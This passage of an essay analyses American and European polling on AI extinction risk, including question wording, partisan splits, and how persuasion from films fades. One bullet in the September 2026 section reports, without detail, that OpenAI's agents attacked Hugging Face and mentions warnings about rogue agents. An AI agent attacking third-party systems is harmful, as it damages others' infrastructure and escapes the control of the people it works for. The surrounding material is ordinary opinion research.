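Some of the variation comes from the polls asking people to judge different things. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent might honestly tell YouGov that it isn't very likely, Politico that the risk is moderate and Quinnipiac that they are very concerned, and each answer could lead to a different headline.

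The answer options also affect poll results, and YouGov's question had no "not sure" option. Suppose that out of 100 people, 30 think AI will probably destroy humanity, 30 think it probably won't and 40 have no idea. If the pollster offers "not sure", 30 percent say it's likely. Without that option, the 40 have to pick a side, and if they split evenly, 50 percent say it's likely, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

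Other answers in the YouGov survey suggest that many people hadn't thought much about the question. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. Those shares add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent thought both were likely. Only 47 percent expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, fewer than the 53 percent who expected it to destroy humanity. A few may have meant that it would do a lot of good first.

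A condition in the question can also raise the level of concern a survey records. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects proper safeguards can agree with that. Just under half of respondents could accurately judge whether AI can deceive humans, so many rated the danger without knowing one of the main facts behind it.

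Answers to policy questions may also depend on the options a poll offers. According to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin çoğunluğu yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report on the Politico poll, 48 percent of Americans thought AI was already good enough and that companies should suspend its development to reduce the risks. Two weeks later Quinnipiac gave people four options, and only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. Another 47 percent chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. So a good part of the support for a halt may come from people who would choose a slowdown if the poll offered one.

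Some changes in a poll's wording make little difference. In April 2023, YouGov asked people about AI alongside eight other possible causes of human extinction instead of on its own, and the share who were concerned about AI hardly changed. It is safest to compare a poll only with earlier polls that used the same question, and to be suspicious of any single figure.

### Worried people who rank something else first

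In Jain's poll, voters who expected extinction put AI among the top two issues they wanted politicians to work on only slightly more often than other voters did. The gap would be much larger if they treated extinction as a political issue. Twenty-seven percent of voters thought extinction likely, and 25 percent thought it likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2 percent who thought it likely and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among the voters who didn't expect it, about 4 in 73, or one in eighteen, put AI in their top two. The figures are rounded, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller.

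The pattern extends beyond the United States. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of Trippenbach's team work, surveyed 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked low among their concerns. Seismic campaigns on AI risk and had reason to welcome a higher ranking, which makes the result easier to trust.

In the April 2023 test, at least four other possible causes of human extinction each worried more Americans than AI did.

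People who rank AI low may still be sincerely concerned about it, but politicians who read the ranking will see that few people would change their vote over AI.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. Jain compares this to abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, polls found that voters disliked the idea of overturning it, but gave little sign of how badly the decision would hurt Republicans. Yank-Jacobs worries that for AI, only a crisis would have the same effect.

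Even voters who care most about AI may find it hard to turn their concern into a vote, because they may not know which party shares it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Twenty-three percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

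### After the warnings of 2023

Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans the same question about how concerned they are that AI might cause human extinction, so its polls can show whether that year's concern lasted.

YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 adults and reported on 3 April that 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. An open letter had recently called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The extinction statement came out at the end of May, and world leaders met at Bletchley Park to discuss AI safety in early November. On 20 November, YouGov found that the share who were concerned was 43 percent. A year later, it was 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs.

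Nobody asked the question before the warnings began, so we can't tell how much they raised concern. But whatever concern they added didn't keep growing, and much of it had probably gone by the end of 2024. A fall of ten points in samples this size is too large to be due to chance. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described this pattern as the "issue-attention cycle", in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, gradually realises how difficult and expensive it would be to solve, and loses interest, often before the problem is solved.

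YouGov (2025) reported that concern about AI, which had fallen, rose again between March and June 2025. Broader attitudes moved more slowly. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of people more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 50 percent in June 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026. Each poll has a margin of error of about two points, so attitudes may not have changed at all, despite a year of much faster progress in AI.

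### September 2026 as a natural experiment

The events of September 2026 look like a good natural experiment, one that researchers didn't arrange but can study as if they had. Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic and Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction got worldwide coverage. American polls about the warnings also made the news abroad, for example in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) in Pakistan's Express Tribune.

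The difficulty is that a lot else was going on.

- In late August, details had emerged of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Quinnipiac's own summary mentions warnings about rogue agents.
- The heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, as Ortutay and Sanders report, and President Trump rejected the idea because he feared that China would get ahead.
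- The midterm elections were weeks away, and data centres had become a prominent subject in some of the major races.

Any change in opinion that month could come from any of these, or from all of them together.

Opinion was also changing before September. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, viewed AI less favorably in 2026, after two years of growing more favorable. In March, 70 percent of people in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent a year earlier. So a rise in worry between spring and autumn might only continue an existing trend.

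The fairest comparison is between polls that asked almost the same question before and after. Several pollsters have asked whether AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey from February, and YouGov (2026) reports two from May.

| | Before September | Late September |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast, all adults | 63% (Pew, February); 71% (YouGov, early May) | 64% (AP-NORC) |
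| Democrats | 71% (YouGov, late May) | 76% (AP-NORC) |
| Republicans | 66% (YouGov, late May) | 54% (AP-NORC) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | March (Quinnipiac) | 53%, little changed (Quinnipiac) |

On this evidence, an exceptionally alarming month of publicity about AI didn't persuade more Americans that it is moving too fast. But the polls aren't perfectly comparable, because Pew offered "not sure", which 16 percent chose, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. Among Pew respondents with an opinion, 75 percent thought AI was moving too quickly. If people who had been unsure mostly chose "about right", this could have hidden a real increase among everyone else. Each poll also has a margin of error of two or three points, so a three-point rise could easily go undetected.

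Worry about the risks did go up. YouGov titled its report on a poll of 18 to 21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the same week. So people may have become more worried without changing their minds about speed, perhaps because most of those who could be persuaded that AI is moving too fast already thought so in the spring.

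The clearest change is that liberals have become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about it in 2023, compared with 61 percent and 44 percent by September 2026. The table shows a similar change on speed, where Democrats and Republicans were 5 points apart in May and 22 points apart in September, though the two polls came from different firms. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, at 70 percent of Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters, according to Anadolu.

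Most of the split between liberals and conservatives may have opened before September, since the two readings were taken three years apart. But the split fits the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 argument that once an issue becomes prominent, people who follow politics tend to adopt the view of their own party's leaders. When hardly any politicians talked about AI extinction, liberals and conservatives worried about it equally. Then a Republican president opposed slowing AI down, while some Democrats called for a slowdown. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that one of them, Senator Chris Van Hollen, wanted to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place". Campaigners who want attention from politicians may have to accept that some of it will put off half the country.

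Democrats and Republicans still agree on much of what the government should do. Similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it.

With support already so high, a warning matters mainly for the political pressure it adds, which polls of this kind barely measure. Jain asked about voters' top two issues in June, so that poll can't show whether AI moved up the list in September. Donations, new members and letters to Congress would be better evidence than these percentages, but their causes would also be hard to separate. A group that gained members that month would have gained some because of Coxon, some because of the attack on Hugging Face and some because a data centre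 was coming to their town. Voters' answers to reporters aren't encouraging for people who campaign on extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his greatest concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks.

### Minutes after reading

Campaigners often get more favourable results than these in their own tests. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to make the public aware of extinction risks, ran some of the first such tests, with participants in the United States and the Netherlands. It asked people to name the events most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, showed them a newspaper article or a video about AI, and asked again. In both countries, more people named AI the second time.

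The survey is partly a memory test. People who have just read an article about AI ending the world may write "AI" when asked what might end the world, even if the article hasn't changed their minds. If the Observatory had shown people an article about asteroids, more of them would presumably have named asteroids. A control group would show how much of the rise came from AI being fresh in people's minds. So would asking the same people again weeks later, when their memory of the survey has faded but any beliefs it gave them remain.

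Other tests measure concern only once. In a small pilot study, 79 percent of participants said they were more concerned about AI after reading for three minutes. They were reporting their own change of mind, which people are bad at. In 2021 the political scientists Matthew Graham and Alexander Coppock showed that when a survey asks whether a piece of information changed people's opinion, many of them give their current opinion instead. A person who was already very worried about AI may well tick "more concerned" because "no change" would look as if they didn't care.

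Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted. The 79 percent includes people who became slightly more concerned as well as people who became much more concerned, so the average change could be small even if all of them reported accurately.

The experiments that had a comparison group, such as Tabi Ward's on victim stories and Johanna Roniger's on frightening articles, found far smaller effects than one would expect from the "four people in five" figure.

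### How fast persuasion fades

All of those results were measured within minutes of the message. Political scientists have studied how long such effects last, most carefully with election adverts. In January 2006, Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas let a team led by Alan Gerber randomise when its adverts started in different parts of the state and how many ran. Support for Perry rose strongly where the adverts were running, but most of the gain had disappeared about a week later.

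Some messages have longer-lasting effects. Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby reported in 2018 that newspaper opinion articles changed readers' views on the policies they discussed, an effect that shrank over the following days but was still there a month later. Effects also persisted in the pooled experiments on films and dramas described earlier.

The most durable changes seem to come from messages that make people do some of the thinking themselves. In a Miami experiment that David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published in 2016, canvassers spoke with voters on their doorsteps for about ten minutes and asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Those voters' prejudice against transgender people was lower for at least three months. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello and colleagues had people who believed a conspiracy theory argue about it with an AI chatbot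 that responded to their particular evidence. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still that much lower two months later.

If this holds for AI risk, a campaign film by itself will have an effect more like that of Perry's adverts, and a question-and-answer evening like Nate Soares's at Harvard may do more lasting good for the few people who attend. Perry's adverts also had to compete with his rivals' campaigns, and people who hear that AI could kill everyone will likewise soon hear somebody else call the claim nonsense or marketing.

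Fading also affects what an effect size means in practice. Suppose a film raises concern by *d* = 0.3, so that 62 in 100 viewers end up more concerned than the average non-viewer. If half of the effect has faded by the end of the month, the figure drops to 56 in 100. For a campaigner who needs people to call their representatives during a vote on an AI bill, the second number matters much more than the first, unless the campaigner shows the film in the week of the vote.

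Even people who stay concerned may not act on it. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had changed what people intended to do, mostly about their health. Intentions changed by *d* = 0.66 and behaviour by *d* = 0.36, roughly half as much. The intended action is clear for a smoker or someone who ought to exercise, but less clear for someone worried about AI.

### Films that people acted on

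Some films have led to action. Grant Jacobsen studied Al Gore's climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, which opened in American cinemas in 2006, by comparing places close to a cinema showing it with places further away. In the two months after the release, people living within ten miles of one bought 50 percent more voluntary carbon offsets, which pay for cuts in emissions elsewhere, relative to everyone else. There was little sign that the new buyers bought offsets again a year later. In a separate study, Jessica Nolan found that viewers of the film knew more about climate change, worried about it more and were more willing to cut their emissions, but a month later they hadn't acted on that willingness.

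The BBC's nature series *Blue Planet II* has a reputation for turning the British against plastic in 2017. When Matilda Eve Dunn and colleagues tested this in an experiment, people who had watched it knew more about the oceans but were no less likely to choose plastic packaging. The reputation may be undeserved, or the series may have worked through the newspapers and politicians who talked about it afterwards, which an experiment on individual viewers would miss.

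*Blackfish*, a 2013 documentary about a captive orca that killed its trainer, Dawn Brancheau, at a SeaWorld park, is a better example. Visitors stayed away, California considered a law against orca shows, and SeaWorld's share price fell by a third in one day in August 2014. In March 2016 the company announced that it would stop breeding orcas. Viewers could act simply by not buying a ticket, which took money from the one company that was plainly responsible.

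*Gasland* (2010), a film about fracking for natural gas, shows how a film can contribute to political action. Ion Bogdan Vasi and colleagues studied the parts of the eastern United States that lie over a large gas field. They found that protests were more likely after local screenings of the film, and that towns with protests were more likely to suspend fracking. People who already opposed fracking probably organised many of the screenings, so the film was probably not the only cause of the protests. Still, it gave them a reason to bring their neighbours together, and their town council had the power to suspend fracking.

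Concern about AI is harder to act on by comparison. People could boycott a chatbot, but companies also sell their models to other businesses, and it's hard to avoid a system that your bank or employer uses. A town council can't prevent an AI catastrophe, but it can refuse planning permission for a data centre, which may be why so much local anger about AI is directed at data centres.

The British drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* is more encouraging for campaigners who need a national law. It told the true story of how more than 900 people who ran small post offices were convicted of theft or fraud because a faulty computer system reported missing money. ITV broadcast it in the first week of January 2024. Within days the government promised to overturn the convictions by law, and Parliament passed the act that May.

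By then, journalists had been covering the scandal for almost fifteen years. The victims had won in the High Court in 2019, and a public inquiry was under way. Ministers already knew what had happened and what the remedy was, and newly furious viewers had something specific to demand. Most people who saw a film about AI today would already support safety rules, but its makers would have to point them to a particular bill.
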